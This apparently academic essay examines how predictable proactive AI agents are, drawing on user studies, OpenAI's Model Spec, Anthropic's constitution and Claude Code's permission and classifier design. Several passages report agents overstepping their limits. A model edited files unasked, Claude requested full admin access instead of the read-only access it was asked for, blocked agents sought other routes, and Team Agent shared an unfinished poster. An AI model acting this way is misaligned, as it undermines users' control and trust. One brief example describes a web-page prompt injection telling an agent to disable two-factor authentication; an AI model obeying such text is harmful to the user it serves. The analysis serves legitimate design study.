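The Nest thermostat, released in 2011, adjusts the temperature itself instead of suggesting changes. It builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make to the temperature, and keeps revising it. If its motion sensor detects nobody for about two hours, it switches to an energy-saving temperature. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed a Nest. People in ten of the households also kept a diary for about three weeks.

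Most of them liked the Nest, mainly because it was much easier to control than their old thermostat. Nine, many of whom kept regular hours, said that it remembered their settings well enough, but eight said that its learning worked badly. One family turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter who was pregnant and disliked the heat. The thermostat, which had no information about why they did this, added the change to its schedule.

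People also had trouble working out the thermostat's rules. One wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it, and how it combined changes made by three people. Another deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, and then the thermostat stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

In one diary entry, a software developer described how a thermostat's mistake led him to give up a function that could have saved energy. The thermostat had registered his house as empty while he was working there, and the temperature reached about 80°F (27°C). He turned the function off but wasn't certain that this would work, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had cooled an empty house all day. He regretted turning the function off but left it off because he expected it to go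 wrong again.

Some people made the thermostat easier to predict by giving it less to learn from. One erased a "crazy" schedule and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day. Others regularly checked the schedule for odd entries. These precautions worked reasonably well, but they took some of the time automation was supposed to save.

Yang and Newman's study had no comparison group, and the thermostat was often wrong as well as hard to predict. If its motion sensor had worked perfectly, the developer wouldn't have had to walk past it. The interviews show what people do about software they can't predict, but not how much trouble a more accurate thermostat would have prevented. Most participants were technically skilled early buyers, so other people would probably have found the device even harder to understand.

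Yang and Newman suggest that users should be able to mark a temperature change as an exception, so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. This wouldn't always help, since people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional. They also suggest giving short explanations while people are adjusting the temperature anyway, because few will study a thermostat for its own sake.

### Learning when software is wrong

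People can work well with imperfect software if they know where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how easily people learn this. In their online game, objects pass along an assembly line, and a simulated AI adviser called Marvin judges whether each is defective. The player can accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and pressing the button earns nothing.

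These amounts give the same threshold as the meeting example. A player should accept Marvin's judgement only if it is more than 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%, likely to be right. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a player who can't tell its good judgements from its bad ones gains nothing on average by accepting them all. A player who knows exactly which ones to reject earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

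Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden rule. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player learned to reject Marvin's judgements of small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds or so.

The researchers hired 25 players for each version. Players earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

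Random exceptions made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, and always right about the others, players still improved with practice. But when it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, only about half the players made the best choice, even late in the game.

Part of that last result may be due to the payments. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting its judgement there earned 4 cents. When it was wrong 15% of the time, accepting earned only 1 cent on average, so players had less to gain from learning the rule. The researchers also excluded the quarter of players who earned least, to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who were trying but confused, so the remaining players may have learned more easily than people usually do.

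For a calendar assistant, the experiment suggests that the pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. If the assistant always misjudges meetings with outside guests, Jonas can learn to check only those. If the same number of mistakes is spread across all kinds of meetings, he has to check every meeting or accept the mistakes he misses.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers look for groups of cases that a system handles well or badly, and describe them to users. Users would then not have to learn these patterns from mistakes, but developers would have to find them first.

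The evidence on patterns of mistakes is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns. Marvin was also much simpler than a current agent. It gave yes-or-no judgements about objects with a few visible features, whereas an agent that reads email and edits documents can fail in ways that a combination of a few features can't describe.

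### When a better version makes things worse

An update can make a system more accurate but less predictable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion study by Bansal's group, used an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. Players' results improved if the new adviser was still right wherever the old one had been, but got worse if it made mistakes in cases where players had learned to trust the advice.

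The payments in the game show how this can happen. Suppose a player has learned which 20 of every 100 objects the old adviser gets wrong. The new adviser gets only 15 wrong, but the player doesn't yet know which.

| Adviser | Player's earnings per 100 objects with old habits | After learning the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Old, wrong about 20 | $3.20 | – |
| New, wrong about 15 of the same 20 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
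| New, wrong about 15 different objects | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last row, the player keeps rejecting 20 judgements that are now correct and accepts the other 80, of which 15 are wrong. The 65 correct ones earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones lose $2.40. A player who took 100 objects to notice would lose $3.00 and would need another 1,500 objects, at 20 cents per 100, to earn it back. Real players would notice sooner, and in the experiment their results settled again after the disruption.

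Compatibility here means the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, which is separate from accuracy. The researchers also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data made the system more accurate, but compatibility could be surprisingly low. Users of a dot may face the same problem without knowing about an update, since OpenAI now routes a dot's tasks to different models. If the new model makes fewer mistakes with invoices but new ones with appointments, a user who has stopped checking appointments will be worse off for a while.

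A developer shouldn't hold back every improvement for this reason. In the example, the new adviser is eventually better whichever mistakes it makes. The case for compatibility is strongest when people rarely see the results of their decisions, because they may never relearn.

### Unrequested help from language models

The menus, the thermostat and Marvin could each do only a few things, but a language model can offer to write the whole presentation, which may affect how people feel about their own work.

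People can benefit from unrequested offers of help. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a chat assistant that gives programmers suggestions without being asked and helps them add the suggestions to their code. In a randomised experiment, they compared how different designs affected productivity and the programmers' experience. They found significant benefits, although details of the design affected how people used the assistant and how well it worked. Programming suits this kind of help because the assistant can see the code that the programmer is working on.

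In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) found that unrequested help can threaten people's view of themselves, a drawback that better timing might not remove. They asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that it came unrequested. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how much it threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence.

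| Imagined help | Average threat | Average willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT. The difference was 1.00 point for the colleague but only 0.33 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's help was more threatening than the colleague's only when people had asked for it. Harari and Amir think that returning favours makes requested help from colleagues feel more comfortable, and that this doesn't apply in the same way to software.

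A second experiment, with 571 people, tested whether AI help feels less threatening when the AI asks first. Participants imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version they asked it for help, in another it offered to produce ideas and waited for an answer, and in the third it attached an unrequested finished draft. The average threat rating was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The last two ratings don't differ significantly, so people found the offer about as threatening as the unrequested draft.

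This result changes when an assistant should ask. In the earlier calculation, c counted only the trouble of reading and answering a question. Suppose we subtract a further 0.1 for any unrequested help, including a question, because it makes people feel less competent. With the earlier numbers, the assistant should then ask only when it estimates a more than 30% chance that help is wanted, up from 20%. The threshold for acting without asking stays at 95%, because we subtract the same 0.1 whether the assistant asks or acts. The assistant should therefore stay silent somewhat more often, but it has no new reason to act without permission.

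The result also doesn't show that permission is unimportant, because the unrequested draft in the experiment changed nothing and the user could delete it. Users would surely have reacted more strongly to an assistant that had already sent the presentation to the client than to one that offered to help.

Participants in these experiments reacted to a short text and didn't use the software or see how good its help was. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help, but the experiments didn't vary the feeling of threat separately, so something else about unrequested help may explain part of the link. The benefits in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggest that useful help might outweigh the discomfort. The discomfort might also fade once unrequested offers become routine, or grow if the assistant keeps correcting work that people are proud of.

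### Short tests of the person being helped

Together, the experiments support unpredictable but accurate software when a wrong guess wastes only a glance, and show that people benefit from knowing where software fails when a mistake is serious, as it was in Marvin's game. None of them varied accuracy and predictability separately for software that acts by itself, so the right balance for a calendar assistant is still a matter of judgement.

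Most of the tests were also short. The menu and toolbar sessions took about an hour or less, and Harari and Amir's participants only read about the help. Aisha's precautions might not appear in such a test, because she would first have to find a meeting moved and then start to doubt her other appointments. Opinions can also change over longer periods. One participant in the Nest study said in February 2012 that the thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what temperature he liked. By August, he was considering removing it and said he felt he had "lost control over it".

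Almost all the participants were the people the software was meant to help, and in the Nest study they were usually the ones who had installed it. In 15 of the 19 households, Yang and Newman interviewed only the installer. One of these installers had set the schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from the rest of his family, who he thought chose wasteful temperatures. The study doesn't include the family's view.

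## Rules and permissions that limit what an agent does unasked

Companies that sell agents write down what an agent may do by itself, because they have to decide this before experiments settle how predictable an agent has to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both train their models on it. The two documents lead to the same behaviour in most everyday cases, but they differ on whether an agent may depart from its instructions when it is confident that doing so would help.

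### What a scope of autonomy contains

A *scope of autonomy* is an agreed set of limits on the goals an agent may pursue and the costs and side effects it may incur without asking again. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) requires such a scope before an agent works independently, since users don't want to confirm every step of a long task. The scope must specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when the agent must stop and ask.

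In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant first replies that it intends to book flights on the given dates and three nights near Canary Wharf, spend at most $4,000, and finish all bookings within 24 hours. Once the user agrees, it can book without further questions. A product's design can also set the scope of what the assistant may do. For example, a programmer who switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically gives the assistant permission to edit the code.

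OpenAI proposes a written record of these limits that software can enforce, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must expire, and the agent then stops until somebody confirms a new one. If the agent hands part of the work to other agents, they must keep to the same limits.

Under the Model Spec, an agent must stay inside its scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. It can tell the user that a wider scope would give a better result, but it must wait for approval. This is a *root* rule, which neither developers nor users can switch off. Users can still agree to a very wide scope, because the rule only requires that someone agree beforehand to what the agent does.

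The same thinking appears in a passage about a user having difficulties with a colleague. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but it may never write to the colleague on its own to sort things out. In a March 2026 account of the document, OpenAI still described an agent that fills in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

### Side effects on users and others

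Even within its scope, an agent should prefer actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, ideally by the agent itself rather than the user. OpenAI counts spending money, sending emails, deleting files and making web requests that contain private data as side effects. When a step is irreversible, the agent can first make a backup or do a trial run that changes nothing, or it can write down what it did and how to repair it. For example, when asked to clean up a mailbox, the assistant in the Model Spec offers to list the unread newsletters before unsubscribing from them, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them.

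OpenAI wants agents to avoid disrupting non-users as well as users, and the non-users would include Aisha, but only the original user or developer can change the scope. OpenAI also wants agents to avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user may not have meant to allow. If the assistant moves Aisha's meeting to an hour that suits her, nobody suffers a bad surprise in this sense, even though she can no longer rely on her calendar. The rule therefore covers harmful mistakes but not most of the unpredictability that welcome actions cause.

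### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare guiding a model by clear rules with guiding it by good judgment. Clear rules let people see in advance what the model will do, make it easier to tell when it has done something wrong, and make it harder to talk the model into bad behaviour. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to rely on judgment, as a company might with an experienced senior employee, and accept that this makes Claude somewhat less predictable.

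They still want firm rules in some cases, mainly when mistakes would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The second condition arguably already applies to calendar assistants, since agents often acted too early or did too much in the HALO tests.

Two passages in the constitution limit how freely Claude should use its judgment to help unasked. A person who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it shouldn't necessarily fix them. Claude should also keep a strong prior towards conventional, expected behaviour, which means it needs a much better reason for an unusual step than for an ordinary one. This comes close to a requirement to be predictable, but people may expect different things. If the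 team's assistant tidies up the calendar, that may surprise Aisha but not Jonas, who has seen it do so before.

### The two meetings and a second bug

Marta let the assistant edit calendar entries and told it to help the team stay organised. Under the Model Spec, permission to edit is only part of a scope. No one has agreed whether the assistant should resolve clashes, how many people it may disturb, or when it has to ask. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions, but it also requires limits that both sides understand, and caution where the user's goals are unclear. So even if resolving clashes seems an obvious part of keeping a team organised, the assistant should describe Wednesday's clash and offer to move the budget review.

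Claude would probably do the same under the constitution, for a different reason. In most offices, whoever called a meeting also moves it, so it would be unusual for an assistant to move the review overnight, and it would need a stronger reason than the trouble this would save everyone.

The documents may lead to different behaviour when nobody can answer the assistant's questions. Suppose the assistant discovers at midnight that the budget is due at eight. A finished draft is ready and the assistant can reach the submission page, but its instructions don't cover submitting anything. Under the Model Spec, it has to wait, even if the team misses the deadline. Under the constitution, Claude would weigh the missed deadline against taking such an unusual step. It might well wait too, but Marta couldn't be sure of that from reading the constitution.

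Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to correct the date on a company's invoices. While reading the code, the agent notices that another function rounds the tax wrongly. Under both documents, the agent would correct the date and only report the rounding error. Reporting it takes one sentence, whereas fixing it unasked could cause trouble the agent can't foresee. Somebody in accounts may already be correcting the tax by hand every month, and after the fix, that correction would introduce an error. The programmer would also have two changes to check, and if the invoices came out wrong, it would be harder to tell which change was the cause.

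If the agent has to change the rounding function to correct the date, both documents allow it, because the request implies that change. The constitution's "not necessarily" gives Claude more freedom to make small unrequested fixes, such as correcting a misspelt comment beside the line it is editing. On a strict reading, the Model Spec requires permission even for that, unless the scope includes tidying up. A programmer might find this requirement absurd for one comment but welcome it when it prevents unrequested changes to forty files.

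Neither document is a reliable forecast of what a model will do. OpenAI writes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith admit something similar about Claude. In Lim and Neo's tests, for example, an OpenAI model sometimes changed files when the user had only asked questions. Both companies also expect to keep revising their documents, so anyone who has studied one may have to reread it.

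### Why give up a known benefit

One argument for making an agent wait, even when it could do something useful, is that people can plan around a firm rule. If the assistant never moves a meeting with outside guests, Aisha can promise a client that hour without asking anyone. If the rule has an exception for moves that are clearly in everyone's interest, she has to guess when the assistant will apply it. Even if the exception applies only twice a year, she doesn't know which two meetings it will affect, so she is less sure of all of them.

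OpenAI gives a similar reason for writing down default behaviour. A model could in theory work out the right answer from general principles each time, but people would then find its behaviour harder to predict.

The agent may also be wrong about when to make an exception. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a year in which its scope requires it to wait, and acting would be better in 10 of them. It recognises 9 of these, but also wrongly sees an exception in 2% of the other 990, or about 20. It therefore breaks the rule 29 times and is wrong 20 times, even though it judges about 98% of all the cases correctly. With the earlier values, a gain of 1 for a wanted action and a loss of 4 for an unwanted one, it gains 9 and loses 80. To break even, it could make only about two such mistakes.

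This result depends on how valuable the real exceptions are. If each were worth 10 instead of 1, the assistant would gain 90 and lose 80 by breaking the rule, but the net gain of 10 would still have to make up for what eight people lose when they can't rely on the rule. Where exceptions are common or very valuable, changing the rule makes more sense than letting the agent break it.

If an agent makes exceptions to its limits for good reasons, an attacker may be able to get past those limits by inventing a plausible reason. In an example from the Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication.

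### What narrow scopes waste

One objection to a narrow scope is that it rules out useful help, especially help that people don't know to ask for, which Kaur and colleagues consider the most valuable kind. Marta can't include the budget's new submission date in a scope if she hasn't heard of it.

The objection is weaker against the Model Spec than it seems, because an agent can always report what it has found and ask for a wider scope. Usually the team only has to put up with a delay and the trouble of answering, but these add up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers who let its coding agent work without asking for approval at each step complete about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Some of this difference may be because busier programmers adopt such a setting sooner.

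The loss is greatest when nobody answers and the matter can't wait. A team can reduce it by agreeing on exceptions beforehand. Marta could decide that if a deadline is less than twelve hours away and she hasn't replied to two messages, the assistant may submit the latest draft that she has marked as finished. The budget would then arrive on time, and everyone would know in advance that the assistant might submit it. Exceptions like this don't help in an emergency that nobody imagined. That loss is probably acceptable for an office assistant but not for an agent that can shut off the gas in an empty house, so that agent's owner should give it a wider scope from the start.

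### Clicking yes out of habit

A more serious objection is that people who are constantly asked questions learn to click yes. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that if a scope is so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to confirming everything. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue* in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

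A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they evidently read them. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being assessed but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The true rate may be higher, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than most programmers, but it would have to be much higher for the prompts to offer much protection.

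The earlier calculation assumed that whoever answers a question answers it correctly. Suppose instead that people always approve the actions they want, but notice only a share r of those they don't want. Then

value of asking = pG − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c.

With the earlier numbers (G = 1, L = 4, c = 0.2), asking has the greatest advantage when p is 0.8, because acting and waiting are then both worth 0. Asking is then worth 0.8r − 0.2, which is positive only if r is more than 0.25. If people catch fewer than a quarter of the unwanted actions, the assistant should never ask, however unsure it is. The testers caught well under a quarter. Marta would probably catch more when asked about her own meetings than the testers did when asked about unfamiliar commands, but perhaps not by the fortieth question of the week.

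Anthropic responded by having software do most of the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a *classifier* reviews actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), and adding the testers' review would have caught only 6 more. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

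The classifier also compares the agent's actions with the request, which in effect enforces limits that nobody had to write down. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

The classifier makes Claude Code safer, but not necessarily easier to predict. Users no longer see each step before it happens. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to finish the job, which the user may not have expected either. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Organisations can also add rules that the classifier must never override, even at a user's request, and these rules are the part that people can rely on.

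The difference between prompts and plans suggests a simpler improvement: asking fewer, broader questions. With the list for the London trip, the user answers one question instead of a dozen. The agent also asks it before starting work, when the user has no half-finished booking to protect by saying yes.

### Designs between acting and silence

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels at which a computer can take over a decision from a person. The right-hand column applies them to Wednesday's clash.

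| Level | What the computer does | What the assistant does about the clash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Ignores it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Lists every free hour that week |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers three times |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests Thursday at ten |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Moves the review once Marta agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Announces the move and waits until noon on Tuesday |
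| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | Moves the review and writes to everyone |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people if they ask | Explains the move if Jonas asks about it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people if it sees fit | Writes to those it thinks need to know |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | Moves the review and accepts no objections |

A higher level isn't always harder to predict. An assistant that handles every internal clash at level 7 is easier to predict than one that switches between levels 4 and 7 based on a hidden estimate.

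Level 6 deserves more attention than it gets. Asking all four people who are due at both meetings requires four answers, but after an announcement only those who object need to reply. An announcement also warns Aisha, who gets no warning when the assistant asks only Marta. It has to reach everyone whose plans would change and leave them enough time to respond. A midnight notice about a meeting at eight is level 7 in practice, because people may not see it in time to object.

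A *preview* shows people what an action will do before it happens. Marta can picture the result if the assistant proposes "Move the budget review to Thursday at ten and send eight new invitations", but she learns almost nothing from "Allow the assistant to edit the calendar?" After a few specific previews, she may also be able to guess what the assistant will propose next, much as users of LookOut could learn from its red tick. A preview can't include facts the agent doesn't have, such as a verbal promise to a client about Thursday morning.

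An *undo* function lets people reverse an action afterwards. This makes mistakes less harmful, but it also leads the assistant to act unasked more often. If the loss from an unwanted move falls from 4 to 1 because Marta can restore the old time with one click, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Aisha will then find more changes in her calendar, though each will be easy to reverse. Undo does little to prevent surprise, so even an agent with a good undo function needs to give notice. Some email programs combine undo and notice by holding each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send".

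With a *fixed trigger*, the agent acts only when a stated event occurs, such as when two internal meetings clash and at least a full day remains. Anyone who knows the trigger can predict the action from facts they can see. "When it's urgent" would not work as a fixed trigger, because the model would have to judge what is urgent. A fixed trigger will sometimes be wrong, for example when someone has deliberately scheduled two meetings together so that people can choose between them. But it will be wrong in the same way each time, so people can learn to work around it, as Marvin's players did.

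A team can also start an agent at a low level of autonomy and raise it with experience. After Marta has accepted twenty suggestions in a row, she might let the assistant make such moves and tell her afterwards. She should give this permission explicitly, as Tang and colleagues require. Experience with ordinary cases is poor evidence about unusual ones, so the permission should cover only the kind of move she has seen.

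People often widen an agent's permissions because they are tired of its questions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Of these users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Such permissions may reflect trust in the agent, but they could equally reflect annoyance, and the settings don't show which.

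### How dots ask for permission

OpenAI's dots use several of these designs together. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also note that a system can work at a different level for each part of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A dot gathers and analyses largely by itself. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that it can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that its research is read-only.

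For actions, the level is usually lower. Keverenge reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and Ortiz reports that purchases inside ChatGPT also need the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, asks the user for approval, and then starts a refund request.

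Users can change these limits through "Custom Rules," which set what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The document also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Users can pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

Separating reading from acting makes a dot easier to predict. As long as a dot only reads, its user won't wake up to a changed calendar, whatever the dot worked on overnight. It can also find a problem the user had never heard of and leave the decision to the user. Reading can still do some harm, because a dot may read messages from people who never agreed to this, and a web search can reveal private information.

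The boundary is less clear for actions. Users have to guess which ones count as sensitive, and an approval can outlast the task that prompted it. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. Someone who approves a login on Monday to check a delivery may not realise on Thursday that the dot still has access to the account. The approval specifies only a website, without the task, budget and time limit set for the London trip. The risk is greater because web pages can contain hidden instructions to the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its protections reduce this danger but do not remove it.

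The Model Spec's requirement that every scope expire is also hard to apply to an always-on agent. If a dot's owner had to renew its permissions every week, they could soon start approving renewals out of habit. If the permissions never lapsed, the dot might go on acting on instructions its owner had forgotten. A reasonable compromise might be to give the owner a monthly summary of what the dot did under each permission and let unused permissions lapse automatically.

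All these approvals come from the dot's owner. When a dot helps an organiser rearrange shifts at a volunteer event, the organiser can preview the new schedule, approve it and later undo it, but the volunteers may not hear of it until their shifts have already changed.

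## People who did not set the agent up

The person who configures an agent knows its instructions and permissions, the reason for each setting, and some of what is in its memory. Other people may know none of this. Suppose the assistant moves a planning meeting from Thursday at four to Friday at nine, although nothing clashes with it. Marta expected this because she recently told the assistant to keep Thursday afternoons free where it can, since Jonas has physiotherapy then. Jonas can guess why the meeting moved. Aisha is baffled, because she had concluded that the assistant moves meetings only when they clash.

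Knowing the reason for a setting helps people predict when it will change. Anyone who knows about the physiotherapy can expect Thursday meetings to return when the treatment ends, but someone who has only noticed that Thursdays stay empty can't. The reason is also private to Jonas, so Marta may be able to tell others the rule without being able to tell them why it exists.

Even the person who set up the agent may not know everything it has been told. If Jonas once told the assistant in a private message that he hates early meetings, and it stored this, he will expect some changes that puzzle Marta.

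### Google's Team Agent

Google ran a proactive agent called Team Agent in more than 20 of its own teams for five months. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people from 11 of those teams. The agent had its own account and took part in chats, shared documents and the bug tracker. Without being asked, it could file bugs, schedule meetings, start documents and comment on how people spoke to each other. It produced over 11,000 responses.

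An administrator in each team chose the folders, documents and parts of the bug tracker that the agent could use by default. Every team member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined, and could adjust its access to particular files. Teams could also list the people it was allowed to start conversations with, which was meant to include only those who had agreed. Adding "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug stopped the agent from reading it. In group chats, the agent did not use what people had told it in private conversations.

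These controls were fairly generous, but they worked only if people could foresee what the agent would do. One participant had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked about it in the chat, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to the poster. The agent had permission to read the folder, and a "#NoAgent" tag would have prevented it from accessing the poster, but the participant had no reason to add one before learning that the agent shared unfinished work. A human colleague would probably have understood that "can't wait to show you" meant the poster wasn't ready to share.

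In another team, the agent tagged the vice president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive wouldn't be fixing. The list of people it could message first didn't prevent this because it covered only direct messages, not tags. The vice president may not have known that the agent could do this, and nothing in the study suggests that they helped set it up.

The unwanted meetings came from a milder kind of help, the suggestion. When people exchanged different views in a chat, the agent sometimes mistook this for a conflict and suggested that they meet. One participant said that they had been doing fine in the chat. Another pointed out that even a suggestion creates a social obligation, because somebody then has the awkward task of turning down a colleague, even if neither of them wanted to meet.

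Yet a third participant was glad when the agent suggested that people in a long exchange turn it into a meeting. Reactions to its private messages about tone differed just as much. One person was impressed when the agent asked an engineering lead to criticise it in private, while another was "freaked" out when it objected to a colleague's sarcastic joke.

The agent also damaged habits that nobody had thought of as part of its job. When it replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and stopped answering, even if the reply was useless. Several people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent couldn't see.

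Participants also praised the agent, and one called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been posted a month earlier and lost in the chat, and the lead approved the document. Some of its unrequested help was valuable too. It politely moved two people's long discussion out of a channel with 1,500 members, and it found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent's freedom to act without being asked led to both its greatest successes and its worst mistakes. A more restricted agent would probably have had fewer of both.

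The study can't show how common any of these reactions were. The researchers sought people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and relied on participants' memories instead of measuring changes in their work. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, in a company whose staff are used to trying new AI, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, although they had no part in the interviews and saw only anonymous quotations. All the participants came from teams that had adopted the agent, so the study covers people who worked beside it without configuring it, but provides little evidence about people elsewhere in the company who received its bug reports and invitations.

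### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

One-time interviews can't show whether people get used to an agent that someone else designed. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of students on a university course, and 48 of the students agreed to the use of their data. In weekly sessions, each team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a chat with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. The agent spoke when triggered, for example by a student going quiet, and took about 30% of the turns.

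The researchers randomly gave nine teams a "cognitive" version of the agent, which questioned quick agreement, and eight a "supportive" version, which drew in quiet members but was not allowed to propose solutions. By the end, most students could identify which version they had worked with, but the researchers didn't test whether students could predict when it would speak.

After the first session, the researchers loosened the limits on both versions and changed how the agent decided to step in. Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions when it said more, and their trust in AI before the course made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can revise their view of an agent they don't control. But these students had to keep working with Alex Ivy. One Team Agent participant had begun to ignore that agent after learning not to trust it, and people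 who ignore an agent won't notice when it improves.

Students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". But teams that had it started with a lower opinion of their collaboration than the other teams and finished with a higher one. Nixon and colleagues consider that the agent may have gradually made quiet members feel welcome, or that these teams may have grown closer by putting up with it together. Teams that found the agent less helpful did tend to improve more. The study had only 17 teams and four usable sessions, so it can't settle which explanation is right. It suggests, though, that a configurer who asks after one week whether people like the agent may get a misleading answer.

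### Homes that someone else made smart

Many people already live with automation that another person chose. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied such homes in 2019 and called the person who wants the devices the "smart home driver". *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) summarises their findings that whoever selects and installs the devices usually has most of the expertise and control, and that the others depend on that person for changes. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) notes that the driver, usually a man, also has a prominent role when something goes wrong.

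Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the two groups pilot users and passenger users. Their survey suggests that this division is common in shared households. In interviews, they found that a smart home reflects its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives. The man who programmed his Nest thermostat by hand to exclude his family's wasteful preferences was a pilot user.

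People who did not set up a system often learn about it when it disturbs them. In earlier interviews that Schulz and colleagues review, people whose partners had automated the home as a hobby first dealt with the system mainly when it disrupted their routines. They then began to watch what the devices did, complain to their partner and collect ideas for improvement. Building a mental model this way is slow, and it works only if the person who set up the system listens to the complaints and ideas.

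An office agent is in some ways worse than a thermostat for the people around it. If a thermostat makes the bathroom too cold, the pilot is probably cold too, and the household can talk about it. Marta doesn't have to live with Aisha's calendar, and she may never find out that Aisha checks it every morning.

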